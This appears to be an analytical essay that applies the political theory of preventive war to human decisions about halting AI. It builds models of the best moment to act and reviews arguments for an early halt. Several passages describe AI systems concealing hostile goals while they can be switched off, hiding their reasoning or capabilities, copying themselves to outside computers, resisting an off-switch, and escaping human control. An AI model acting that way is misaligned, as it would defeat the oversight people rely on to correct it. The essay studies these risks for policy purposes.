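# Windows of opportunity and when humans should act against a rising AI capability

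## Van Evera's theory of windows and how it applies to humans facing AI

In the study of war, a window of opportunity is a period in which a side can act with an advantage that it is losing. A window of vulnerability is a period, coming or already begun, in which that side is weaker than its rival. Both ideas belong to a theory of why states fight, which the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera worked out in most detail. In this theory, a state that expects to lose relative power has a reason to go to war early, while it can still win.

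The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems keep becoming more capable, while humans mostly do not. Today people can stop training a system, restrict its use or switch it off. Some researchers expect later systems to reach a point of no return, the level of capability at which people could no longer halt or constrain them. If such a point lies ahead, humans are the declining side, AI systems are the rising side, and the humans' window to act is closing.

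People who accept that much still disagree about when to act. Some want a halt now, meaning a stop to the training, use or improvement of AI systems above some level. Some would wait for a warning sign chosen in advance. Others would wait as long as they safely can, since AI progress brings benefits in the meantime. And some doubt that humans should behave like a power that strikes before it declines.

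### The hypothesis

The third of Van Evera's five hypotheses about power and war in *Causes of War* (1999) is that war becomes more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply. The declining side would rather fight now than later, while the rising side wants to avoid war until the shift is over. Van Evera argues that these incentives don't cancel out because a window also damages the means by which the two sides could settle. Most of his argument concerns that damage.

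Windows differ in what the declining side stands to lose. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing weakness in defence. A window can be both if a state expects to fall from dominance to helplessness. Windows also differ in length. In 1914 Germany saw a long window and a short one at once. The long one would last about three years, because Russia planned to complete a military build-up by 1917. The short one would last only weeks, because it depended on the German army mobilising a month faster than the Russian army. In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera separates "tactical" from "strategic" windows without defining either term, but he probably means this difference in length.

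A window can open for internal reasons, as when a state's economy or army grows faster than its rival's, or for external ones, as when alliances change or a war elsewhere ties down a rival's forces. Arms races also open windows unless both sides build at exactly the same pace. Secrecy makes this problem worse because a state that cannot see a rival's build-up reacts late.

How much a shift in power matters depends on how easy conquest is, as Van Evera (1998) illustrates in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. Suppose one state has twice the forces of another, and the ratio then reverses. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer it, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change, so there is no window. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, the first state could conquer the second before the reversal, and the second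 could conquer the first afterwards. Similarly, a rise in AI capability closes a window only if it crosses a level at which one side can impose its will on the other.

### How a window leads to war

Van Evera lists seven effects of windows. The simplest is preventive attack, in which the declining side strikes early to avoid fighting later on worse terms or bargaining later from weakness. Whether an early strike is worthwhile depends on the declining side's chances of winning now and later, and on how likely a later conflict is.

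A state may also become bolder without wanting war. Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, the German chancellor in July 1914, thought his country's window justified risking a war against France, Russia and Britain but was too small to justify starting one. Windows also encourage what Van Evera calls touchstone arguments, in which leaders reason that a rival who fights over today's demand would have fought later anyway, so a crisis does no harm and reveals the rival's intentions.

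Shifts in power also make promises hard to trust. A rising state may sincerely offer good terms, but both sides know that the declining state will be unable to enforce them later. Van Evera cites Arab leaders in Palestine in the 1930s, who doubted that an agreement with the Zionists would survive the growth of the Jewish population.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses the bargaining model of war, a standard tool of political science, to explain the same difficulty. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the pot. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, which is less than the whole pot, so some peaceful split always gives both sides more than they expect from fighting. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth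 of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so any split that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

A power shift can rule out every such bargain. Goldstein describes a version with two rounds. In an example with invented numbers, each round has a pot of 1. Whoever wins a war in the first round keeps both pots, less the fifth that the war destroys. The declining side would win a war in the first round with probability 0.9, but in the second with probability only 0.1.

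- War now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to the declining side.
- Under peace, the rising side can hand over the whole of the first pot, which is worth 1. In the second round it could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining side can count on 0.28 at most. The total is 1.28.

So the declining side attacks. Yet both sides would have preferred a split of 1.6 to 0.4 over war, since the rising side expects only 0.16 from a war now. The split fails because it requires the rising side to make a concession in the second round, when nobody could force it to. Van Evera notes one way out, an agreement that freezes the two sides' relative power and so shuts the window. He thinks this is rarely possible between states, because diplomacy seldom controls the forces that open windows.

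A declining side also hurries its negotiations or breaks them off, and so misses settlements it could have found with more time. In 1939 the Soviet Union ended talks with Finland and attacked before the Finns realised that refusal meant war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, American policymakers had time to find an alternative to attack. Most of them favoured an air strike for the first three days, and the idea of a naval quarantine, which President Kennedy eventually chose, took shape only on the fourth.

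Rising states have reason to hide what they want, because an open grievance could provoke a preventive attack, but a dispute can't be resolved while one side conceals it. The rising state may also come to expect an attack and strike first if it sees an advantage in that. A state that has safely completed its rise can still cause a war by demanding more. In this last mechanism, which Van Evera takes from the political scientist Robert Gilpin, states want privileges in proportion to their power, and states that have declined often refuse to yield them, partly for fear that one concession will invite the next demand.

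Windows are less dangerous when the declining state can find new allies or rebuild its own strength, and when the two sides have little to quarrel about. Sometimes a rising state delays a war for so long that the dispute fades. Van Evera considers such cases uncommon.

### Preventive and preemptive action

People often confuse preventive and preemptive action. Preventive action means acting now because a later conflict would go worse, though no attack is imminent. Preemptive action means acting first in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Japan's war against Russia in 1904 was preventive, since Russian strength in the Far East was growing and the Japanese general staff argued that such a favourable moment would not return. Van Evera's notes give Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example of preemption.

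For Van Evera, the deeper difference between preemption and prevention is who has the incentive to attack. An advantage in moving first gives both sides a reason to preempt, while a shift in power gives only the declining side a reason to start a preventive war. The two also need different remedies, because better warning of an attack reduces the danger of preemptive war by making surprise harder but doesn't stop a shift in power.

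The distinction also applies to AI. Governments act preventively if they stop the training of a new system because its successors might escape control. If engineers cut the power to a system they have caught copying itself to outside computers, they act preemptively, or nearly so. Most proposals for a halt are preventive, and better monitoring alone would not resolve the concern behind them.

### How good the evidence is

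Van Evera tested the theory on Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. He asked whether leaders who saw large windows behaved as the mechanisms predict, and whether they gave the predicted reasons. For the most part they did, but the American case fits less well. The United States held a large but temporary military lead over the Soviet Union. Its policy hardened and President Eisenhower briefly considered preventive war, but no such war came. Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction. He explains it by the window's limited size, because American superiority was going to fade into parity, not inferiority, and war looked very destructive. He concludes that windows of this kind can lead a state to risk war but not to start one.

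In a review of the book, Stam (2002) thought that Van Evera had succeeded in framing his hypotheses but had done less well at testing them. That seems fair, since three cases are few and Van Evera chose two of them partly because very large windows, real or perceived, had opened there. Dong Sun Lee's book examines fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries, some of which led to war while others passed peacefully. He argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether the declining state plans to win by manoeuvre or by attrition. If he is right, decline alone predicts rather little, and much depends on what the declining side can do about it.

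Van Evera's own reservation goes further than either of these. He writes that windows "have been far more common in the minds of leaders than in reality". He thinks perhaps ten of the wars he discusses would not have started without a window or the belief in one, but many preventive wars, possibly most, were disasters for the states that began them. He judges that Germany had no window in 1914, and that Japan's in 1941 was large but still too small to make attacking the United States worthwhile. The few successes he lists are Japan in 1904, Israel in 1967 and the United States against Iraq in 1991. An imaginary window has the same effects as a real one, because leaders act on what they believe. He does not know why they so often imagine windows.

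### Humans as the declining side

Goldstein applies the theory to humans and AI most directly. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out much weaker systems, which pose little threat, and much stronger ones, against which humans would have nothing to bargain with. The window is the period before AI systems become that much stronger. It is a window of both opportunity and vulnerability, since humans would go from having full control over AI systems to having none.

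Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift toward AI. Models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power (scaling laws). Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems may also come to do much of the work of building their successors, so that each gain speeds up the next (recursive self-improvement). He draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that a rapid shift leaves the declining state less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation. Sudden jumps are probably worse than steady growth, because two sides can adjust a bargain step by step when power shifts gradually.

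Two likely disputes, over whether an AI system may improve itself and whether humans keep an off-switch, would be especially hard to settle because they are disputes over power itself. A compromise that allows some self-improvement allows some of the shift in power that humans fear, and a system that accepts an off-switch accepts a weaker position in every later dispute.

The other mechanisms have counterparts too, though looser ones. Releasing an AI system because it behaved well in tests resembles signing a treaty with a rising state. Good behaviour from a system that people can still switch off is weak evidence of how it would behave once they no longer could, just as a rising state's promises are weak evidence of its later conduct. A system with goals that its developers would reject would have the rising state's motive for hiding them. And people who believe that time is short may skip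 checks that would have corrected a mistake, as governments have done.

### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference is that humans build the rival. In 1941 Japan was building 320,000 tons of warships and the United States 900,000, and Japan had no peaceful way to slow American shipyards. AI systems grow because people buy chips, supply electricity and run training, and people can stop doing these things without attacking anyone. Freezing relative power, a remedy Van Evera thought was rarely available to states, is therefore open to humans in principle. Goldstein recommends a version of it, with limits on how fast capabilities grow and a ban on AI systems improving AI systems. The historical record is also a weaker guide here, because most of what made preventive war ruinous, such as new enemies and an aroused opponent, has no obvious equivalent in a decision not to train a model.

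A declining state has a government that can make that decision for it, but humanity is divided into many competing states and companies. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of stopping short of superintelligence, describes a trap in which no participant can stop alone, because as long as one commits to racing, the others feel that they must race too. A country that halts on its own may slow AI progress somewhat, but it also opens a window for itself against the countries that carry on.

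States could also apply the logic of windows to each other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that rivals of the United States may take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. This could happen even if AI cannot technically deliver the dominance they fear, which fits Van Evera's point about perception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful that states would go to war over this, because policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence and may well dismiss it as science fiction. The paper adds that the same complacency could lead them to underestimate the risk from AI systems that escape control. Humans could then fail to act during their own window against AI.

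The rising side may not be a single party either. Goldstein considers one powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents, and a company or government formed by different AI systems, and he thinks his argument covers all three. But the differences among them may matter. He himself suggests building AI systems with varied designs so that they would find it hard to act together, which would make them a weaker rival.

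An AI system may also have no aims against humans. Goldstein assumes that its goals conflict with human goals, arguing that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. These are reasons for concern, but they do not establish that a given system is hostile. In Van Evera's theory, a power shift between states with few conflicts of interest is not very dangerous, because the declining state has little reason to expect a war later. A state can also seldom change what its rival wants, while developers shape an AI system's goals in training, however imperfectly. Humans could use any time they gain to improve that work, and a declining state has almost no equivalent option.

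### The range of human action

Van Evera's declining states choose mainly between war now and the risk of war later, with threats and hard bargaining in between. Humans facing AI have more options. The mildest is pacing, which slows the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Limits on deployment are the next step up. They let developers train a capable system but keep it away from certain work, the open internet or research on its own successors. A halt stops training above some level, for a time or indefinitely. Shutdown, the strongest option, takes existing systems out of use.

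These steps affect the window differently. Pacing makes it last longer but doesn't move the point of no return. Limits on deployment work more like a stronger defence in Van Evera's arithmetic, because a system of a given ability can do less and would need more ability to get beyond control. A halt keeps the balance where it is for as long as people observe the halt, and a shutdown moves the balance back toward humans.

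A mistaken early step against AI also need not be final in the way that a mistaken war is, because a developer can resume a paused training run and a regulator can lift a limit that proves needless. Shutdown is harder to classify. Shutting down a system that cannot resist is an administrative decision with an economic cost, but shutting down one that can resist would be the first act of the kind of conflict that Van Evera's theory describes.

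## How growth, detection lag and lost benefits set the best moment to act

A declining side has to choose when to act as well as what to do. Humans lose benefits they could have had safely if they halt AI development too early, but a halt no longer works if they wait too long. Simple models from political science and economics show how the best moment depends on the speed of AI progress, the delay before people react and the benefits lost during a halt. The worked examples use illustrative inputs, so the resulting dates are not forecasts, but the examples show which inputs change the best moment most.

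### Now or later

The simplest model has only two moments. It generalises Goldstein's two-round example, in which each round has a pot worth 1 and whoever wins a war now takes both. The declining side would win a war now with probability pH, and a war in the second round with the lower probability pL. War costs the declining side cA and the rising side cB. (These are fixed amounts, whereas Goldstein's war destroys a share of the pot.)

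- War now is worth 2pH − cA to the declining side.
- Peace is worth at most 1 + pL + cB to it. That is the whole first pot plus the most that the rising side would concede in the second round, when it could expect 1 − pL − cB from fighting.

The declining side fights when the first amount is larger, which means when 2pH − pL − (cA + cB) exceeds 1. Suppose pH is 0.9 and the two costs add up to 0.2. The declining side then fights if pL is below 0.6. For example, the expression equals 1.3 when pL is 0.3, so the declining side fights, but only 0.9 when pL is 0.7, so it does not.

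An early war is worthwhile if a side's chance of winning will fall by more than its present chance of losing plus the total cost of war. A side with even odds today never meets that condition. Humans, however, could almost certainly stop any AI system at present. If pH, their current chance of winning, is set at 1, they should act whenever their chance of losing later exceeds the total cost of acting now. A low-cost measure is therefore worth taking against even a modest danger.

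In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage game of this kind. As the theory predicts, players fought fewer preventive wars when the power shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit to later concessions.

That model has only two moments, so it cannot show how long a declining side can safely wait. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds time and poor information. In its model, one state can work on nuclear weapons while another watches. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapons seem imminent and then attacks. Because it sees progress only imperfectly, the weapons sometimes arrive by surprise, and it may sometimes fight a war by mistake.

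### One more month

Suppose that running and improving AI brings a benefit of b each month, and that crossing the point of no return causes a loss of D. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per month of crossing, given that it has not happened yet. Another month of development brings a benefit of b and an expected loss of h × D. Continuing is worthwhile while the benefit is larger, so humans should stop when h reaches b/D.

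The same result follows from calculus. Let F(t) be the probability that the crossing comes before month t, and f(t) its density. Stopping at month t is worth b times the expected number of months before the stop or the crossing, whichever comes first, minus D × F(t). The slope of this value is b(1 − F(t)) − D × f(t), which is zero when the hazard rate, f(t)/(1 − F(t)), equals b/D. If the hazard rate rises over time, the best moment to stop is when it reaches b/D.

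Now suppose that the expected crossing date is month 24 and that the uncertainty around it follows a normal distribution. The best month to stop then depends on the standard deviation and on D:

| Cost of crossing (D) | Standard deviation of 3 months | Standard deviation of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 months of benefit | Month 15 | Now |
| 100 months of benefit | Month 17 | Month 8 |

In the top row, b/D is 0.1% a month. With the narrower spread, the hazard reaches that level at month 14.6, when the chance that the crossing has already happened is still below 0.1%. With the wider spread, the hazard is about 0.13% a month today, so humans should stop at once even though they expect the crossing to be two years away.

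The best time to stop therefore depends heavily on how uncertain the date is. With a standard deviation of three months, a tenfold change in D moves the stop by less than three months, while tripling the standard deviation moves it by at least nine. People who agree on the expected date and the size of the disaster can still disagree about whether to stop today if one of them is less sure of the date.

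Doubt about whether a point of no return exists affects the best time to stop less than the shape of the uncertainty about when it would be crossed. If there is an even chance that it exists, the stop in the top row moves from month 14.6 to month 15.3 with the narrow spread, and from now to about month 2 with the wide one. A normal distribution makes an early crossing very unlikely, which makes it safe to wait. If the crossing were equally likely in every month, with an average wait of 24 months, the hazard would be about 4% a month from the start. Humans would get no warning by waiting, and they should stop now in all four cases.

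D is probably the most contested input. If it includes every future generation, it becomes so large that almost any hazard justifies stopping. It is smaller for someone who counts only people now alive and also counts what they lose from delay, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. It also calls any such estimate very speculative, which seems right.

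### A threshold that nobody sees

Environmental economists have long used this stopping rule for lakes and ice sheets that collapse past some unknown level of pollution or warming. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) gives the general form, which is to stop once the gain from another small step equals the hazard rate times the damage. The hazard applies to each step into untried territory rather than to each month. This suits AI, because the point of no return is a level of capability. The months in the table are therefore best read as months of development, and time spent in a halt does not count towards them.

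The difference matters when development pauses. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) studies the extraction of a resource that collapses if it falls below an unknown level. As long as reserves stay above their previous low, the owner runs no risk of collapse and learns nothing more about where that level is. By the same reasoning, AI systems no more capable than earlier ones would be safe to run, provided that crossing the threshold is immediately apparent.

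Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates state hazard, the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes the step hazard but leaves the state hazard, which declines only as safety research makes progress. In this model, slowing down without making progress on safety increases the total risk, because people spend more months with each dangerous system and still train every stronger one.

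Gan's scenario takes its main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. On his figures, a one-month pause would carry a risk from systems already in use of about 0.2% if it came at the start and over 40% if it came just before the end. He presents these results as consequences of his assumptions, but they show that a late halt may have to include shutting down existing systems as well as stopping work on new ones.

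The crossing may also go unnoticed. Liski and Salanié assume that the disaster follows the crossing after a random delay, and that people see only the disaster. The delay itself gives little reason to take more risk, because with an average delay of two years and a discount rate of 3% a year, the damage still counts for about 94% of its full value.

With a delay, however, people can no longer be sure they are still on the safe side of the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they have already crossed it, and disaster follows a crossing by a year on average. After a year's halt without a disaster, that chance falls to about 4%. Liski and Salanié show that the best policy may therefore be to stop and later resume, when cutting back would limit the damage from a disaster already on its way. When cutting back would achieve little, a higher chance of having crossed makes the best policy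 less cautious, since there is less left to protect.

If the point of no return is truly final, a later halt achieves nothing, and the second case applies. But loss of control could be more gradual, and then having kept the systems weak would help. Treating quiet months as evidence can also mislead, because an AI system that had escaped control, unlike an ice sheet, might hide its condition until it was ready to act.

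Fast growth further weakens the evidence from survival. In *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) compare two histories that end at the same level. If the rise came early and the level then stayed almost flat, survival is good evidence that the threshold still lies ahead. Survival is almost no evidence of this if the rise is recent. AI development now looks like the second history, so the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the latest systems are safe.

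### Allowing for the lags

A halt takes effect some time after people should want one, because they first need time to notice the dangerous capability (the detection lag) and then to decide on a halt and carry it out (the response lag). If capability doubles every d months and the two lags add up to L months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the halt takes effect. The trigger, the observation that sets off the halt, must therefore be set no higher than 2^(−L/d) of the no-return level.

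With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a total lag of 9 months, the capability doubles two and a half times between trigger and halt, so the trigger must be set at about 18% of the no-return level. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, it can be set at about 42%.

| Total lag | Doubling time of 3.6 months | Doubling time of 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56% | 75% |
| 9 months | 18% | 42% |
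| 18 months | 3% | 18% |

These percentages only make sense for a measure of capability that can meaningfully double, such as the length of task a system can complete. If humans would lose control to systems that can do 1,000-hour tasks, with the faster growth and a 9-month lag they would have to react to systems that can do tasks of about 180 hours.

The formula depends only on the ratio of lag to doubling time, so halving the lag has the same effect as halving the speed of progress. Preparing for a halt or slowing development would let governments and companies set the trigger higher and act on better evidence. Faster progress would require a lower trigger. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months halfway through a 9-month lag, as it might if AI systems sped up AI research, the trigger would have to be about 7%.

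These calculations assume that humans know when the point of no return will come. If they don't, they have to set the trigger lower. When the crossing date has a standard deviation of 3 months and D is 1,000 months of benefit, the halt has to take effect by month 14.6. With a 9-month lag, capability has to reach the trigger level by about month 6, more than 18 months before the expected crossing. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that level is about 3% of the expected no-return level, compared with 18% if the crossing date were known.

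In the more relaxed case, with D at 100 months and a standard deviation of 9, the halt was due in month 8, sooner than a 9-month lag allows, so people should start work on it now. A trigger as low as 3% would also produce many false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much would be lost in a halt and how easily it could be reversed.

### Waiting for better information

The analysis so far assumes that humans learn nothing while they wait, except that no disaster has happened. In practice, research might show how dangerous the next systems are. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more changes the value of an irreversible choice. Their example was a piece of wild land. An owner who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, but development can't be undone. Comparing average costs and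 benefits misses the value of keeping the choice open.

Fisher (1997) sets out the algebra of option value in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Someone who decides today picks the action that is best on average, while someone who waits can see which case occurs and pick the best action for it. The average of the best outcomes is never lower than the best average outcome, and the difference is the option value.

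Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being safe, which would bring 100 months of benefit, and a 20% chance of taking AI past the point of no return, which would lose 1,000 months of benefit. Building it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120 months. Never building it is worth 0, so if people had to decide once and for all now, they should give it up. But suppose a six-month halt would show whether the system is safe, and would use up six of the 100 months. Halting, then building the system only if it is safe, is worth 0.8 × 94, or about 75 months. The option value is therefore about 75 months of benefit, compared with never building the system.

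That value disappears if the six months teach people nothing, a condition Fisher stresses. It also disappears if they can't lift the halt afterwards.

Waiting does not always mean halting, and people often appeal to the same theory in order to put off regulation. Both choices can be hard to undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example in which a policy to end some pollution costs $2 billion and prevents expected damage worth $2.5 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it now. But in ten years people will know whether each ton does more or less harm than they expected, and in the milder case they would not want the policy. Changing the assumptions changes the best moment to act:

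- If nobody can recover the $2 billion, waiting ten years is better by $0.087 billion.
- If people can recover 90% of it by dropping the policy later, acting now is better by $0.098 billion.
- If the cost is unrecoverable but the pollution clears half as fast, acting now is better by $0.162 billion.

The last result mixes two effects, because pollution that stays longer also does more total damage. The second case is more useful for AI because its benefits and uncertainty are the same as in the first, and being able to undo the policy is enough to reverse the decision.

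Pindyck also finds that the value of waiting depends only on the good outcome, in which the policy turns out to be unnecessary. Making the bad outcome worse and the good outcome better by the same amount therefore strengthens the case for waiting. This seems perverse for a catastrophe, and it is probably wrong for AI, because the model assumes that people who wait and then get bad news can still adopt the policy, which humans can't do if they cross the point of no return while waiting.

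Halting AI can also cause irreversible harm. A rival country may take the lead and keep it, and people may die of illnesses that AI-assisted medicine would have cured. Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that in environmental policy the irreversibility of sunk costs and inflexible politics often outweighs the irreversibility of the damage. This finding concerns damage that is serious but limited, so it may not apply to a permanent loss of control.

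A reversible halt makes earlier action more attractive. The stopping rule assumes that each month of halt loses a full month's benefit, b. If people would recover 90% of that benefit after restarting, each month loses only a tenth of b, which has the same effect on the rule as multiplying D by ten. With D at 100 months of benefit, the best time to stop moves from month 17 to month 15 with the narrow spread, and from month 8 to now with the wide one. Someone who expects to recover 90% of the benefit should therefore stop on the same day as someone who expects a permanent halt but fears a disaster ten times worse.

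However, research during a halt may not answer the question, because some facts about a technology emerge with time and others only when people scale it up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) models both kinds of learning for a regulator who does not know how a firm learns. In the model, a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, adjusted over time, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. This favours pacing over both a full halt and unrestricted development, at least where each step is small enough that a mistake would be survivable.

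### More than one decider

No single decision-maker in AI bears every loss and enjoys every benefit. Suppose three companies share the loss from a crossing equally, and each counts only its own third. Each then wants to stop at three times the hazard rate that a single decision-maker would choose. With D at 1,000 months of benefit, this delays the stop modestly, from month 15 to month 16 with the narrow spread and from now to month 3 with the wide one.

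Competition for the lead does more harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model, in which three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger. They finish the critical period of development in 18 months, with an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for roughly two thirds of that gap, and the rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it creates for the others. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed 75%. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so it loses ground and achieves only a small part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

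Racing also reverses the standard prediction of options theory, that investors will wait when the stakes are large and the outcome is unclear. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are instead accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan models their race as a contest to move first. The option to wait is worth little to a country in such a contest if a rival can take it away.

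## The case for stopping now

A trigger for halting AI works only if people can see the danger while they can still act on it. Those who want to halt AI now doubt that people will see it in time. They think the decisive evidence may arrive only after it is too late to act, so humans have to decide whether to stop without it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, make the starkest case for stopping now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AI systems may end up with strange drives instead of good aims, and that very smart systems would rearrange the world to suit those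 drives, killing people as a side effect. Others who want an early halt are less sure. One puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and some think even 10% would be reason enough to stop.

### Evidence that may come too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, bases his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) on this premise. The 50% estimate is his. He doesn't claim it is precise, and uses it to convey that several basic disputes about AI safety are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and he thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

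Evidence of dangerous capabilities may come late partly because AI systems may conceal them. Irving lists four skills that an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and coordinating many agents. He thinks companies already train for similar abilities, and that the most capable models increasingly hide their thoughts. A system that hid its thoughts well could also hide how good it was at the other three skills.

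In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop a dangerous capability. They expect the hardest safety problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, tests on weaker systems can't show whether those problems have been solved, and testing the advanced systems is too dangerous.

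Some evidence does arrive early. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that recent incidents already show that development at full speed is unsafe. He cites one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as security failures at AI companies. But if we can learn from these incidents, we could learn more from later ones, which gives some support to waiting for a clearer warning. Westover replies that a driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even if she knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than she expects.

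### Lopsided losses

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. She isn't very worried about badly designed rules either, because they would usually slow AI down by accident. She also thinks that if people stopped AI and it was as valuable as its supporters believe, they would probably restart it fairly soon. She compares the fear that they never would to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

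Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction from AI is unacceptable by the standard governments apply to other hazards. In the nuclear industry and elsewhere, governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Deciding whether to stop now requires some estimate of how likely the loss is, as well as how large. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is a strong reason to study the problem, and he has agreed to advise an institute that does so. But he is unsure how worried to be, and the estimate of lives saved is only as reliable as the 0.1% figure behind it.

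When humans should stop depends heavily on the probability of crossing the point of no return. Under the stopping rule in the previous section, they should stop when the hazard rate reaches b/D, where b is a month's benefit and D is the loss from crossing that point. Suppose the loss equals 1,000 months of benefit, so the limit is 0.1% a month, and the danger is spread evenly over ten years.

- A 50% chance of catastrophe over the decade is about 0.58% a month, far above the limit.
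- A 10% chance is about 0.09% a month, just below it.
- If people would recover 90% of the delayed benefits after restarting, the limit falls to 0.01% a month, and any chance above about 1.2% over the decade justifies a halt.

So Grace's claim that restarting would be easy matters about as much as the estimate of the danger. The calculation also assumes that a halt removes the danger. A halt that only postponed the danger would be worth much less, so the case for stopping depends on what people do with the extra time.

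Some critics think a halt could do permanent harm. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Wolajacy thinks AI progress depends on sustained investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away and leave only the slow improvement of chips. This is a good reason to expect a long delay but only a weak reason to expect a permanent end, since better chips would keep making AI cheaper to build.

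The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* raises the harder problem that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause might lead to permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some of the powers they propose, but they consider the present course more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. Since either course could end in permanent disaster, people have to compare how likely the two disasters are.

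### The time that alignment may need

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, calls extinction the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like the current understanding of alignment.

Training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers inside it, and nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues note that developers have not yet solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden material, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they are weak evidence of how many years a solution would take.

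In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. He is answering Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who believes companies can build AI safely and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

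Scher and colleagues accept that a short pause might be enough if AI systems could do most of the alignment research and developers were far more careful than they are today, but they would not count on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They would therefore prepare for a long halt, which leaders could end early if the research went well.

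### Control over chips and companies

At present, training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and count. Scher and colleagues base their draft agreement on this. The United States and China would lead a coalition, aim for worldwide membership and check each other's compliance. The main terms are:

- **Training.** The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and would leave smaller ones alone.
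- **Chips.** Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- **Research.** Members would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.
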